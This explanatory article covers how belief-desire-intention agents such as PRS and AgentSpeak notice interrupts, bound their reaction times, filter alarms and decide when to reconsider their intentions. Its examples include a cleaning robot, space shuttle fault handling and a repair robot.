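# How BDI Agents Handle Interrupts and Reprioritise Their Goals

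## What a BDI agent is and where an interruption can enter

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that keeps explicit records of its beliefs about the world, its goals (the "desires") and the plans it has committed to (the "intentions"), and uses them to choose its next action. Programmers use BDI agents for robots, monitoring systems and other software that has to run for long periods in surroundings it does not control. Most BDI agents descend from the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which researchers at SRI International built in the 1980s and tested on tasks including fault diagnosis for the space shuttle.

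A BDI agent usually has several tasks under way at once, and eventually something happens that affects them, such as a warning light coming on, an open door turning out to be shut, or a person giving a new order. An interruption occurs when the agent puts its current work aside to deal with such an event. The difficulty of handling interruptions stems from the notion of an intention, which the builders of BDI programs took from philosophy.

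### Intentions as commitments

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), the philosopher Michael Bratman asks why people form intentions about the future when they could wait and decide on the spot. One reason is that deliberation takes time and effort, so people can't do much of it when they need to act. Deciding early lets them use earlier deliberation to guide what they do later. The other reason is that intentions help people coordinate with others and organise their own activities. If Bratman intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday, his spouse can plan to meet him, and he can arrange the rest of the weekend around the flight.

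An intention commits a person in a way that a desire does not. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) points out that a person can reasonably want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that there is time for only one. Intending to do both, with that knowledge, would be irrational, because intentions have to fit together into a single plan that could succeed given what the person believes. A plan may start as little more than a goal, but the person must also fill in the means by the time they are needed.

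These demands give an agent a definite problem to solve and narrow the options it has to consider. Because Bratman intends to fly on Sunday, he has to decide how to get to the airport. Taking the afternoon limousine would clash with his plan to meet an old friend, so he rules it out and compares only a cab and a bus on speed, convenience and cost.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this account into a design for a computer program. They were concerned that no real agent can do unlimited computation in an instant, and that the longer it deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in a way that invalidates its assumptions. In their design, the plans an agent has already adopted limit how much further reasoning it has to do, because it normally rules out options that conflict with those plans without weighing them carefully.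 Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, gives the example of an agent that has decided to cook for a family of four over a weekend. It has to think about groceries, but as far as that plan goes it can ignore music stores.

For this to work, intentions have to stay in place most of the time. Someone who kept reconsidering the Sunday flight would gain little from having decided on it, so Bratman treats leaving an intention alone as the default. Intentions also tend to become harder to change over time, as other plans come to depend on them.

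People and programs form plans on incomplete information, so some new information should make them reconsider. A cleaning robot that never reconsidered would keep vacuuming until its battery died. Bratman and colleagues describe a tension between the stability that lets a plan save effort and the openness to change that an uncertain world requires. A program with no intentions would deliberate afresh at every moment, and a warning light would be one more fact to weigh. Intentions save time by settling certain questions in advance, and each interruption may reopen them.

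### Planning first, reacting, and reactive planning

*Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1987) described PRS at a time when planning robots usually had a plan constructor and a plan executor. The constructor worked out the entire course of action, down to primitive movements, before the robot did anything. The executor then ran the plan and could hand control back for a repair if a step went wrong. Planning everything first is attractive because the constructor can check beforehand that the sequence leads to the goal.

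Georgeff and Lansky object that much of the information a plan needs becomes available only while the agent is acting. A driver going to the airport, for example, chooses a lane, a turnoff and a speed by looking at the road. Searching for a complete plan can also take a very long time, and these systems took that time however urgent the situation was. They could replan, but only towards the same fixed goal. Bratman and colleagues similarly criticise the assumption that the world doesn't change during planning. The replanning modules that researchers added later still assumed that the world didn't change while the plan was being repaired.

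At the other extreme, a designer can connect sensor readings directly to responses. In the purest version, the machine has no explicit goals. It turns when it senses an obstacle ahead, for example. It reacts quickly but has no record of a task, so it cannot put one aside and resume it later. Georgeff and Lansky thought the reactive robots of their day were well suited to low-level sensing and movement. However, research on these robots dealt almost entirely with navigation and had not yet produced systems that could reprioritise their goals, defer plans or abandon them.

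Reactive planning, the approach PRS took, keeps the goals but avoids constructing most plans from scratch. Programmers write the plans in advance and store them in a plan library. As events arrive, the running agent picks stored plans that suit them. The body of a stored plan consists largely of further goals, and the agent decides how to reach each one only when it gets to it. It can therefore start a plan before working out the details of the later steps.

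SRI's mobile robot Flakey used route plans roughly like "travel to the end of the corridor, turn right, go to the third room on the left." How it steered along the way depended on whether it was between two walls, beside an open door or at a junction. Flakey worked out its route before setting off, but it did so by running a stored plan, which an event could interrupt like any other.

### The parts of PRS

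PRS has a database of beliefs, a set of goals, a plan library, a record of current intentions and an interpreter that works on the other four. The beliefs are statements in first-order logic. A user supplies some at the start, such as the layout of a building, and the program adds others through observation and inference as it runs. The goals describe behaviour over a period of time. A goal may be to make a condition true, to test whether it is true, or to keep it true.

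Each procedure in the plan library, called a knowledge area in PRS, has two components. The invocation condition specifies when the procedure is useful, and the body is a network of subgoals that can include branches, loops and recursion. The invocation condition can refer to a goal, so that the procedure starts when the agent has something to achieve, or to a belief, so that it starts when something has happened. For example, seeing an emergency light can start a procedure even though no current task called for it.

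An agent's intentions are the procedures it has chosen but not yet finished. The 1987 version kept them on a stack. Later versions used an intention structure, a partially ordered set in which one intention can have precedence over another. The interpreter matches beliefs and goals against the procedures' invocation conditions, adds a chosen procedure to the intentions, and continues executing them. New beliefs and subgoals appear as it does so, which may make more procedures relevant.

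Some procedures, called metalevel plans, act on the agent's own goals and intentions instead of the outside world. The database can record the agent's current goals, and a metalevel plan can respond to these records, for instance by choosing between two procedures that would both achieve a goal or by ranking two conflicting goals.

Georgeff and Lansky imagined Flakey as an astronaut's assistant on a space station. The robot is on its way to fetch a wrench when a light signals a malfunction in one of the station's jets. The fault has higher priority, so the robot diagnoses and corrects it, then goes back to fetching the wrench. In the trial, a person at a keyboard simulated the malfunction. Flakey stopped what it was doing, whether planning a route or driving along a hallway, and began a diagnosis that followed actual space shuttle procedures.

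### One reasoning cycle

In 1996 the computer scientist Anand Rao condensed the main features of PRS into a small programming language, AgentSpeak. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011) sets out the rules of the AgentSpeak interpreter precisely enough to follow step by step.

An AgentSpeak plan has a trigger, which is the event it responds to, a context, which is a condition on the agent's beliefs, and a body, which lists what to do. In an example from Vieira and colleagues, a concert announcement triggers a plan that applies if the agent likes the artist. The plan's body sets the goal of booking tickets. That goal triggers a second plan, which applies if the telephone is not busy. Its body looks up the venue's number, calls it and continues through the booking to the choice of seats.

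An intention in AgentSpeak is a stack of plans. The plan for the original event is at the bottom, and plans for subgoals go on top as those subgoals arise.

Events wait in a set until the interpreter gets to them. External events come from changes in belief, typically after sensing, which takes place outside the interpreter. Internal events come from the agent's own plans, when one of them reaches a subgoal and needs another plan to achieve it. One pass of the interpreter, the reasoning cycle, then runs as follows:

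1. Process one message from the inbox, if there is any.
2. Select one event from the set.
3. Find the relevant plans, meaning those whose trigger matches the event.
4. Keep the applicable ones, whose context holds according to current beliefs.
5. Select one applicable plan.
6. Start a new intention with that plan if the event was external. If it was internal, put the plan on top of the intention that produced the event.
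7. Select one intention.
8. Execute one step of the plan at the top of it.
9. Clear away anything that has finished, and begin again.

The choice points are the selection of an event, a plan and an intention. The programmer supplies a function for each, which in principle stays the same while the agent runs. The language requires very little of these functions beyond picking a member of the set they are given, so AgentSpeak itself does not prioritise a fire alarm over a concert announcement.

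An interruption therefore enters as an event, or as a message that gives rise to one, and it can stall at any of the three choices. The event function may select another event first and leave the alarm in the set. If the alarm is selected but no plan is applicable, the formal rules discard the event, although Vieira and colleagues note that working interpreters normally start a procedure for handling plan failure. Even when there is a suitable plan, the agent only gains one more intention, and the intention function can keep advancing the old ones.

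For most steps in a plan, the interpreter simply passes an action to the agent's effectors (such as its motors), checks a belief or changes one. When a step is a subgoal, the interpreter creates an internal event for it, removes the whole intention from the set of intentions and attaches it to the event. The intention stays suspended until a later cycle selects the event and finds a plan for the subgoal. Intentions are routinely suspended this way, even when nothing urgent has happened.

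### How this differs from a processor interrupt

Programmers know the word "interrupt" mainly from hardware. When a timer or keyboard signals a processor, the processor finishes its current instruction, saves its place in the program and jumps to a handler, a short routine whose address the system has set in advance for that signal. When the handler ends, the program resumes from the saved place. The processor can respond to an interrupt between any two instructions, unless the software has temporarily switched interrupts off.

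A BDI agent normally cannot respond to an interruption until the current step of its reasoning cycle ends. An event may reach the machine at any moment, but the interpreter selects an event only once per cycle, and a single step can take millions of processor instructions. If a programmer has written a long route calculation as one step, everything else waits until it finishes. The length of a step therefore affects the agent's reaction time, which is the time it takes to notice an event.

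A hardware signal triggers its one handler, while a BDI event may have several plans, and the agent's beliefs at the time determine which are applicable. The old intention remains among the others, and the agent resumes it when the intention function next selects it, rather than through a built-in return.

In a real robot, a hardware interrupt may record a voltage reading almost immediately, but the reading does not affect the robot's plans until it has become a belief and the interpreter has selected the resulting event. Under the formal rules, a step ends once the interpreter has passed the action to the effectors, but the wheels may keep turning long after that. Stopping them requires a further action from some plan.

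### A cleaning robot with a low battery

Suppose a cleaning robot has these plans, written in slightly simplified AgentSpeak. A plus sign marks something new, and an exclamation mark indicates a goal to achieve. The context comes after the colon, and the body comes after the arrow.

```
+dirt(R)      : true            <- !clean(R).
+!clean(R)    : true            <- sweep(R,1); sweep(R,2); sweep(R,3).
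+battery(low) : dock(free)      <- brush(off); !at(dock); charge.
+battery(low) : not dock(free)  <- brush(off); call_owner.
```

The library also contains a plan for driving to the dock. The robot is cleaning the kitchen, so it has one intention, a stack with the first plan at the bottom and the second on top. While the interpreter is processing the first row, the battery falls below its threshold and a sensor detects dirt in the hall. Neither event has any effect yet, because the interpreter is in the middle of a step.

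In the first cycle, the event set contains `+dirt(hall)` and `+battery(low)`. The programmer has put battery events at the head of the queue, so the event function selects `+battery(low)`. A function that took the oldest event first might start with the dirt. Two plans are relevant to a low battery, but the robot believes that the dock is free, so only the charging plan is applicable and the plan function selects it. Because the event was external, the plan becomes a new intention alongside the kitchen one. The intention function ranks charging higher here, though it could still choose the kitchen intention and have the robot sweep another row. The interpreter then executes the first step of the charging plan, which turns off the brush. The kitchen intention has not changed, and its next step is still the second row.

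In the second cycle, the dirt in the hall is the only event waiting. The interpreter selects it, finds the first plan and creates a third intention. The intention function again selects the charging intention, whose next step is the subgoal `!at(dock)`. The interpreter turns this subgoal into an internal event and suspends the charging intention until it has found a plan for reaching the dock.

The set of intentions now contains only cleaning tasks. If the third cycle begins by selecting `+!at(dock)`, the driving plan goes on top of the charging intention, which returns to the set in time for the intention function to choose it, and the robot can start for the dock. But if the robot has meanwhile detected dirt in the bathroom, the event function might select that event first, because a rule that favours `+battery(low)` does not necessarily favour `+!at(dock)`, which contains no reference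 to the battery. The intention function would then have only cleaning tasks to choose from, and the robot would keep cleaning on a low battery, even though its programmer had ranked charging above cleaning.

If the robot does reach the dock and charges, the kitchen intention is still where the first cycle left it. Its next step is to sweep the second row of the kitchen, but the robot is at the dock with its brush off.

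## Noticing an alarm in time

In the cleaning example, the event `+battery(low)` was already waiting when the reasoning cycle began. Before that, the robot had to sense the voltage, turn the reading into a belief and finish the step it was executing. The designer needs to know how long this can take and under what conditions the alarm never becomes an event.

### From a sensor reading to an event

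A BDI interpreter compares what the sensors report with what the agent already believes, and creates events only for the differences. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm for this comparison. The agent first collects its percepts, statements such as `battery(low)` that describe what the sensors currently detect. If a percept is missing from the beliefs, the interpreter adds it and queues an event with a plus sign. It then deletes any belief that the sensors no longer confirm and queues an event with a minus sign. Taken literally, the deletion step would also remove a floor plan that the owner had typed in, since no sensor reports it, so a working interpreter has to keep track of which beliefs came from perception.

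A condition that persists produces only one event. While the battery stays low, for example, the percept matches the existing belief, so the interpreter queues no more events. This keeps the queue short but gives the agent only one chance to react. If no plan is applicable when the interpreter selects the event, the interpreter discards it under the formal AgentSpeak rules, and the battery can keep draining without causing another event.

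A very brief condition may produce no event. If someone presses and releases a stop button during a robot's one-second step, the percepts before and after the step are identical, so the interpreter finds no difference. To prevent this, the hardware has to hold the signal until the interpreter next collects its percepts.

The programmer's choice of percepts also affects the number of events. If the sensor reports the battery's charge as a percentage, a fall from 37 to 36 removes one belief and adds another, which makes two events. Reporting only `battery(low)` avoids most of these, although a charge that hovers around the threshold can still switch the belief on and off. Using two thresholds reduces this switching. For example, the sensor could start reporting a low battery at 20 per cent and stop only when the charge is back above 25.

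The interpreter then has to find plans for the event. In *Decision-Making in an Embedded Reasoning System* (Georgeff and Ingrand, 1989), PRS does this by unification alone, which means comparing two expressions and filling in the variables to make them match. The trigger `dirt(R)` matches the belief `dirt(hall)` by setting `R` to `hall`. PRS performs no deduction at this stage. If an agent believes there is smoke in the kitchen and has a rule that smoke means fire, these will not trigger its plan for fire. The programmer has to write a plan for smoke, or a metalevel plan that draws the conclusion. Georgeff and Ingrand accepted this restriction because deduction can take any length of time, so PRS could not guarantee how soon it would notice an event if it used deduction here.

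### How long an event can wait

In *Managing Deliberation and Reasoning in Real-Time AI Systems*, Ingrand and Georgeff (1990) derive an upper limit on how long PRS can take to notice an event. Suppose the longest single action takes *p* seconds, at most *n* events arrive per second, and the interpreter needs at most *t* seconds to find the applicable plans for each event. In the worst case, an event arrives just after the longest action has begun. It waits *p* seconds for the action to finish, then waits while the interpreter finds plans for all the events that have arrived in the meantime.

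Call the whole delay *R*. At most *nR* events arrive during it, and matching them takes *nRt* seconds, so

*R* = *p* + *nRt*

which gives

*R* = *p* / (1 − *nt*).

The product *nt* is the share of the interpreter's time spent matching events, and the formula holds only if *nt* is below 1. For an agent with *p* = 1 and *t* = 0.02, matching takes up a fifth of the time at 10 events per second, and the delay is at most 1.25 seconds. At 40 events per second, the delay is at most 5 seconds. In those 5 seconds, 200 events arrive and take 4 seconds to match. At 50 events per second, matching would take up all the time, and the delay would have no upper limit.

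The table shows what happens to the limit if the designer halves the length of the longest action or the time needed for matching.

| Events per second | *p* = 1, *t* = 0.02 | *p* = 0.5, *t* = 0.02 | *p* = 1, *t* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 s | 0.63 s | 1.11 s |
| 40 | 5 s | 2.5 s | 1.67 s |
| 49 | 50 s | 25 s | 1.96 s |
| 50 | no limit | no limit | 2 s |

Shorter actions reduce the delay at every event rate, but the guarantee still fails at 50 events per second. Faster matching raises that limit. The delay grows very steeply near the limit, so an agent that does well in tests at 40 events per second could become dangerously slow if a new sensor adds nine more.

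The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the designer's figures for *p*, *n* and *t*. The event rate is hard to estimate because a fault can set off a burst of events. The programmer has more control over the length of an action, since a long calculation can usually be split into short steps. Ingrand and Georgeff found a maximum of one second satisfactory for their space shuttle application, though they expected that other applications might need shorter steps.

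An action may still overrun if it depends on a slow network or a jammed motor. *Agent programming with priorities and deadlines* (Vikhorev, Alechina and Logan, 2011) addresses this in AgentSpeak(RT), a version of AgentSpeak for real-time work. The interpreter stops any action that exceeds its expected execution time but keeps it in the plan so the agent can retry it in a later cycle. The programmer must therefore make sure that rerunning a half-finished action does no harm.

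The PRS limit also depends on the interpreter matching every waiting event in each cycle. The original AgentSpeak interpreter selects only one event per cycle. If every cycle ended in a one-second action, the agent would handle at most one event per second. With 10 arriving every second and the oldest going first, the queue would grow by about nine events a second, and each new alarm would wait longer than the last. An event function that puts alarms first prevents these growing delays for alarms, as long as they arrive less often than cycles run. Vikhorev and colleagues instead made AgentSpeak(RT) go through all the waiting events in each cycle, and they prove that its reaction time is bounded under certain assumptions.

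### Reaction time and response time

After noticing an alarm, an agent may have to think about what to do. According to Ingrand and Georgeff, the limit on reaction time in other systems of the time depended on how complicated their decision procedures were. PRS makes its more complicated decisions by running metalevel plans, which consist of short steps like any other plan. If PRS needs a minute to compare two repair procedures, it still checks for new events after each step, so the limit on its reaction time holds however long it deliberates.

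Response time, which runs until the agent has finished dealing with the event, has no such limit in general. The agent may have to choose between several ways of handling the event and decide whether to suspend or end its other tasks, and these decisions can take arbitrarily long. Noticing an event also does not ensure that the agent acts on it first. When several plans are applicable and no metalevel plan chooses between them, the PRS interpreter picks one at random, so the agent could notice a jet failure within a second and then start a routine job.

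Ingrand and Georgeff suggest two ways to limit response time. A programmer can require every decision procedure to finish within a fixed time, which they consider adequate for many applications. Alternatively, the programmer can write a metalevel plan that acts as a scheduler. It stops all other tasks, including unfinished decisions, within a fixed time and starts a handler for the event using whatever information is available. The scheduler must also have a guaranteed maximum running time.

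Georgeff and Ingrand argue in *Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning* that users can prove that PRS handles every new event in bounded time if they can analyse the timing of the metalevel plans. The event handlers also need time limits, but some of them have to wait for the outside world. For example, when a pressure regulator on the shuttle fails, one procedure opens the valve of the alternate regulator and then waits for the tank pressure to fall below 300 pounds per square inch. The astronaut cannot hand the valve over to the onboard computers before then, because they would shut it again. Users cannot determine how long the pressure will take to fall by analysing the program alone.

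For the cleaning robot, the difference between the two times affects where the designer should set the low-battery threshold. The remaining charge has to last while the robot notices the event, chooses a plan and drives to the dock from the farthest room. A reaction time of 1.25 seconds is probably a small part of that time, but it may be far too long if someone steps in front of the wheels.

Ingrand and Georgeff measured both kinds of delay in a simulation of the shuttle's Reaction Control System, the small jets that control which way the shuttle points. They simulated a failed pressure sensor, a failed regulator and a leak in a test that lasted about six minutes on a Sun workstation. Besides response time, they report two shorter delays within the interpreter's cycle. One usually averaged a few sixtieths of a second, and neither exceeded a second. Some of the longest delays arose because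 two PRS agents shared one computer and had to take turns.

These results are encouraging, especially as the researchers had not optimised the code and their measuring probes slowed it down. However, the computer was lightly loaded, since it could have run the same application three times faster than real time. The test therefore provides little evidence about what happens when events arrive almost as fast as the interpreter can match them. Six minutes of typical faults also cannot establish a worst case, so the guarantee depends on the derivation.

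The response times were much harder to interpret, because many procedures had to wait for a pressure to drop or for an astronaut to flip a switch. But Ingrand and Georgeff report that, in the mission controllers' experience, PRS carried out its procedures much faster than a person could.

### Readings that look like faults

An agent that notices every event will also notice many that turn out to be harmless. Georgeff and Ingrand give an example from the shuttle application. When an astronaut closed a valve, it took about two seconds to move. During that time, the switch was set to closed while the indicator still showed the valve as open. The indicator then passed through a striped "barberpole" reading, which could also mean that something was wrong. PRS started a task for each of these apparent faults, as well as the task of closing the valve.

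The tasks did not alert anyone immediately. The task for the barberpole reading, for instance, suspended itself until the switch and the indicator agreed or 10 seconds had passed. If the indicator still showed the barberpole after that, PRS warned the astronaut or mission controller. Otherwise the task ended. This spared the crew a false warning whenever they moved a valve, but when a valve had jammed, the warning came up to 10 seconds late.

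A false alarm can also be dangerous if the agent responds to it too quickly. In another simulated fault, a pressure sensor on a propellant tank jammed at 170 pounds per square inch, although the true pressure was a normal 245. The false reading set off a low-pressure alarm. The PRS agent that ran the malfunction procedures asked a second agent, which handled the sensors, to confirm the pressure. The second agent had meanwhile detected that the tank's two sensors disagreed.

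A metalevel plan made the second agent check the sensors before answering. If it had answered at once, it would have averaged the two readings and reported 207. During the check, the agent waited a few seconds in case the disagreement between the readings was temporary, then looked for a reading outside the normal limits. It disregarded the jammed sensor and reported 245, and the first agent concluded that the alarm was false.

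Because of that one broken sensor, PRS had to handle the low-pressure alarm, the disagreement between the sensors, and the loss of the shuttle's protection against excess pressure, which also used that sensor's readings. Since one fault can have several consequences, a designer can't assume that alarms will arrive one at a time.

### Filtering what reaches the agent's attention

Norman and Long, in *Alarms*, consider an agent that has more goals than it can think about. They start from an observation, made by Herbert Simon in 1967 and by others, that a fixed list of goals is not flexible enough for an agent in a changing world. The agent has to set itself new goals as events occur, but only a few will need action at any moment, and working out which ones takes time. Norman and Long therefore propose running a crude test, of the kind the philosopher Aaron Sloman had called "fast but stupid",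 before any careful reasoning.

In one design, the agent sets an alarm for each goal in advance. Each alarm has a numerical intensity, and the agent considers the goal only when this intensity reaches a threshold common to all alarms. To set the alarm, the agent estimates the goal's deadline, how long the work will take and the earliest time it makes sense to start. The intensity rises linearly from that earliest time to the last moment the agent could start and still meet the deadline. The maximum intensity reflects the goal's importance.

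Norman and Long give the example of a warehouse agent preparing an order of perishable goods. Suppose that the customer will arrive at 17:00, that the order takes an hour to prepare, and that the goods would spoil if the agent started before noon. Suppose also that the alarm's intensity rises steadily from 2 at noon to 10 at 16:00. With a threshold of 5, the agent first considers the order at 13:30. The threshold rises as the agent gets busier. With a threshold of 8, the agent would not consider the order until 15:00, and with a threshold of 12 it would never consider it. Norman and Long recognise that a high enough threshold can shut out a goal even when its alarm is at full intensity.

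The agent's existing commitments have the opposite effect. When the agent evaluates an alarm, it adds the time these commitments will take to the current time. If it has an hour of commitments and the threshold is 8, it considers the order at 14:00 instead of 15:00. Being busy therefore makes the agent harder to interrupt, but also makes it look further ahead, since it has less free time before the deadline.

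Unexpected events can temporarily raise an alarm's intensity. Small monitoring routines, which Norman and Long call demons, detect dangers such as the failure of a plan and opportunities to achieve a goal with little effort. At 14:00 the intensity of the order's alarm is 6, below the threshold of 8, so the agent would normally leave it for another hour. If the plan for preparing the order fails and this adds 3 to the intensity, the total reaches 9 and the agent considers the problem immediately.

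Norman and Long implemented their alarms in a simulated warehouse agent. The design suits warehouse work, where most goals can wait and missing one means losing an order. It is riskier for emergencies, because the threshold is highest when the agent is busiest, and an agent is likely to be busy when several things have gone wrong at once. A programmer can give safety alarms a maximum intensity above the highest possible threshold, but this works only if few alarms are set that high, because the filter has no effect on them.

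The filter also does not reduce the number of events the agent has to notice, because the demons still examine every relevant change. It only saves the reasoning that would have followed. To lower the event rate *n* in the formula for reaction time, the designer has to discard or combine readings before they become events. This is more drastic, because no plan can then respond to the lost information, including plans that another programmer adds later.

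The choice between too many alarms and too few depends on how much harm each mistake would do. An unnecessary alarm takes a little matching time and perhaps a pointless check, but missing a real one can be much worse, particularly since a persistent condition does not produce a second event. For rare and dangerous conditions, it seems better to let doubtful signals through and check them afterwards, as PRS did with the jammed pressure sensor. Early filtering makes more sense for readings that change constantly and seldom matter, such as small changes in a battery's charge.

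### Attaching reactions to goals

An agent can also be designed to react only to events that matter to its current tasks. In most BDI languages, a plan for handling an alarm stands by itself in the plan library. Bordini and colleagues object that such a plan has no explicit goal. A robot with a low battery goes to its charging station to keep the charge above a certain level, but only the programmer knows this, because the agent has no record of why it is going. The best reaction may also depend on what the agent is trying to achieve at the time, which a separate plan does not take into account.

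They propose that every plan should have a goal as its trigger. Reactions to changes in belief become rules inside these plans, and the plan library contains no reactions outside them. In a simplified notation, with braces around everything that belongs to the plan, the cleaning robot could have

```
+!clean(R) {
    <- sweep(R,1); sweep(R,2); sweep(R,3).
    +battery(low) : dock(free) <- brush(off); !at(dock); charge.
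}
```

A plan can also have a goal condition, which is a test of whether the agent has already achieved the goal. The main changes to the AgentSpeak reasoning cycle are these:

1. Before selecting an event, the interpreter checks the goal conditions in each intention, starting from the bottom of the stack. If one is true, it drops that plan along with any subplans above it.
2. If the selected event is a change in belief, the interpreter searches every intention for a matching rule whose context holds. Wherever there is one, it inserts the rule's steps before the intention's next step.
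3. If the selected intention's next step is a subgoal, the interpreter goes straight through the cycle again, and keeps doing so until it has an action to execute.

Suppose the battery runs low while the robot is sweeping the first row of the kitchen. The interpreter finds the battery rule in the cleaning intention and inserts the rule's steps before the second row. The robot's remaining steps are now to turn off the brush, go to the dock, charge, and sweep the second and third rows. In ordinary AgentSpeak, charging would be a separate intention, and the robot might alternate between charging and cleaning. Here, the charging steps must finish before that cleaning task can continue.

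Keeping the reaction within the task can make a robot with several tasks repeat the reaction, because the interpreter inserts the rule's steps into every intention that contains the rule. If the robot has one intention to clean the kitchen and another to clean the hall, and both contain the low-battery rule, a single low-battery event sends it to the dock twice.

The design may also lengthen reaction time. The interpreter searches all the intentions for each change in belief, so matching is likely to take longer as the agent takes on more tasks. Bordini and colleagues acknowledge that checking the goal conditions adds to the work. The algorithm collects new percepts only between actions, so if the agent must work through a long chain of subgoals before it reaches an action, it notices nothing new until then, however short its actions are.

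Bordini and colleagues added the new features to two agent platforms, Jason and ASTRA, and tested them on a bidding task. One agent announced a job, other agents replied with bids or refusals, and the first agent awarded a contract. In the Jason test, the researchers used eleven bidders and varied the number of negotiations running at once. The total time grew in proportion to that number. The extended versions of Jason and ASTRA were both faster than the originals.

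Part of the gain in Jason came from ignoring messages. In the ordinary version, bids began arriving while the first agent was still announcing the job, and the agent wasted time considering plans that could not yet apply. In the extended version, the rules for bids were relevant only while the agent had the goal of collecting them. The ordinary program also had to check repeatedly that it was not awarding the same contract twice. Bordini and colleagues caution that the speed advantage may be specific to this application. They measured how long the negotiations took and did not test how soon an agent notices an alarm.

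Ignoring events that are irrelevant to current goals saves time in a negotiation but could be dangerous in an emergency. Under this algorithm, an alarm has no handler unless the agent is pursuing a goal whose plan contains one. When the cleaning robot finishes its work, the battery rule disappears with the cleaning intention. If the battery then runs low, the interpreter updates the robot's beliefs and queues an event, but the robot does not respond because no remaining intention contains a handler. When the owner later asks it to clean the hall, the new intention contains the rule, but the robot already believes that the battery is low, so no new event triggers the rule and the robot starts sweeping.

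A programmer can avoid this by giving the robot a permanent goal of keeping its battery charged and putting the rule in the plan for that goal. The robot should adopt the goal as soon as it is switched on, and the plan must not end while the robot is running. Putting the rule only in this plan also prevents the robot from going to the dock twice. The plan should begin by checking the current charge, because a battery that was already low when the robot adopted the goal may never produce another event.

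## Deciding whether the news justifies rethinking

After an agent notices an event, it has to decide how the event affects the work already under way. In AgentSpeak, a low battery gives the cleaning robot a new intention to charge, but no step of the reasoning cycle checks whether the old intention to clean the kitchen is still worth keeping. Researchers call this check reconsideration. It takes time even if the agent ends up keeping the intention.

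An agent that reconsidered its plans after every event might never act. Suppose the cleaning robot needs four seconds to think over its plans, and something in the house changes every three seconds. If it restarts its thinking at each change, it never sweeps a row. But if an agent never reconsidered, it would keep working on goals it could no longer reach. In *Intention reconsideration in theory and practice*, Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues describe Milou, a robot that collects potato crisps from two production lines in a food factory and takes them to a laboratory. If Milou's route goes through a closed door and the robot cannot detect that its plan has failed, it will circle outside the door forever.

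The designer therefore has to give the agent a test for which events warrant deliberation. The test must take much less computation than the deliberation itself, or the agent might as well deliberate every time.

### The filter and the override

Bratman and colleagues place such a test before deliberation. In their design, one component generates ways to carry out existing plans, and another, the opportunity analyser, generates options in response to changes in the world, including ways to avoid threats. A compatibility filter normally removes options that conflict with existing plans, and the rest go on to deliberation.

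The exception is the filter override, a set of conditions under which the agent should consider an option even though it conflicts with a plan. If an option meets one of these conditions, the agent reopens the conflicting part of its plan and weighs the two against each other. Flakey, the robot fetching a wrench on the space station, can't repair a jet at the same time, so the repair conflicts with its errand. A designer would presumably make any jet malfunction an override condition, but not the discovery of a slightly better wrench.

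The filter has to be fast, so Bratman and colleagues suggest that it could check only whether a new option overlaps in time and place with the actions the agent already intends. They accept that such a filter will make mistakes. A "leaky" filter lets through some options that conflict with the agent's plans, and a "clogged" one blocks some that don't. Because the override works in parallel with the filter, the agent still considers an alarm that has its own override condition, even if a clogged filter blocks it.

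Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when a conflicting option triggers the override, and bold when it does not. They illustrate both with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie has gone to fix a faulty video display and has brought a new picture tube, expecting to replace the old one. The table sorts their six scenarios by whether the override is triggered and whether that turns out to be the right choice.

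| Override | What Rosie finds | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Fires, rightly | The contrast is turned down | Rosie turns it up, which is far cheaper than a new tube |
| Fires, wrongly | The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Rosie repairs it, but comparing the options cost more than the repair saved |
| Fires, wrongly | The old tube is repairable but so old that it will probably fail again | Rosie replaces it as planned, after a wasted comparison |
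| Does not fire, rightly | There is a different spare tube, which is worse | Rosie uses the tube it brought, as it would have done after deliberating |
| Does not fire, rightly | The spare is slightly better, but comparing the tubes would have displaced important work | Rosie uses the slightly worse tube and gets on with the other work |
| Does not fire, wrongly | The spare is slightly better, and comparing the tubes would have been quick | Rosie misses a cheap improvement |

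Triggering an override can be a mistake even if the agent switches to a better plan, because the time spent deliberating can outweigh the improvement. An agent can also be right to carry out an action that is worse than an alternative it knows about.

No designer can eliminate these mistakes. As Bratman and colleagues point out, if an agent deliberated only when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change, it could skip the deliberation and make the change. Reducing one kind of mistake also tends to increase the other. If picture tubes are very expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever a way of avoiding a replacement turns up, even though some comparisons will be wasted. If spare tubes are much alike, Rosie should ignore them and accept that it will occasionally miss a better one.

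Bratman and colleagues also suggest that an agent could adjust its override, raising the thresholds when it spends too much time on fruitless deliberation and lowering them when it misses too many opportunities. This seems reasonable for everyday choices, such as which spare part to use. It would be dangerous for a fire alarm, because a long run of false alarms would raise the threshold, and the agent might never have experienced a real fire that would lower it.

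### Blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment

Some events give the agent a reason to drop an intention even when no better option is available. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, use formal logic to define three strategies for this:

- A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved it.
- A single-minded agent keeps an intention until it believes either that it has achieved it or that it can no longer do so.
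- An open-minded agent keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved it, or until the intended result is no longer one of its goals.

An open-minded agent also drops intentions it believes to be impossible, because in Rao and Georgeff's logic it cannot have them as goals.

An example from *GROVE*, Leask's doctoral thesis on how BDI agents should revise their intentions, shows how the strategies differ, though the thesis uses it for another purpose. A Mars rover sets out to collect a rock and discovers that it is the tip of an enormous buried boulder. A blindly committed rover would keep trying to collect it, whereas a single-minded or open-minded rover would give up. Suppose instead that the rock is an ordinary one, but the scientists no longer want it and the rover has dropped the goal of collecting it. Collecting the rock is still possible, so only the open-minded rover would leave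 it.

In Leask's example, the rover later backs up to its collection bin and slips on loose dirt, tipping one of its rocks into the bin and another onto the ground. Under any of the strategies, it should now drop its intention to deposit the first rock, which is already in the bin. Its original plan for depositing the second no longer works, but it may still be able to pick that rock up, so a single-minded rover would keep the intention and look for a new plan.

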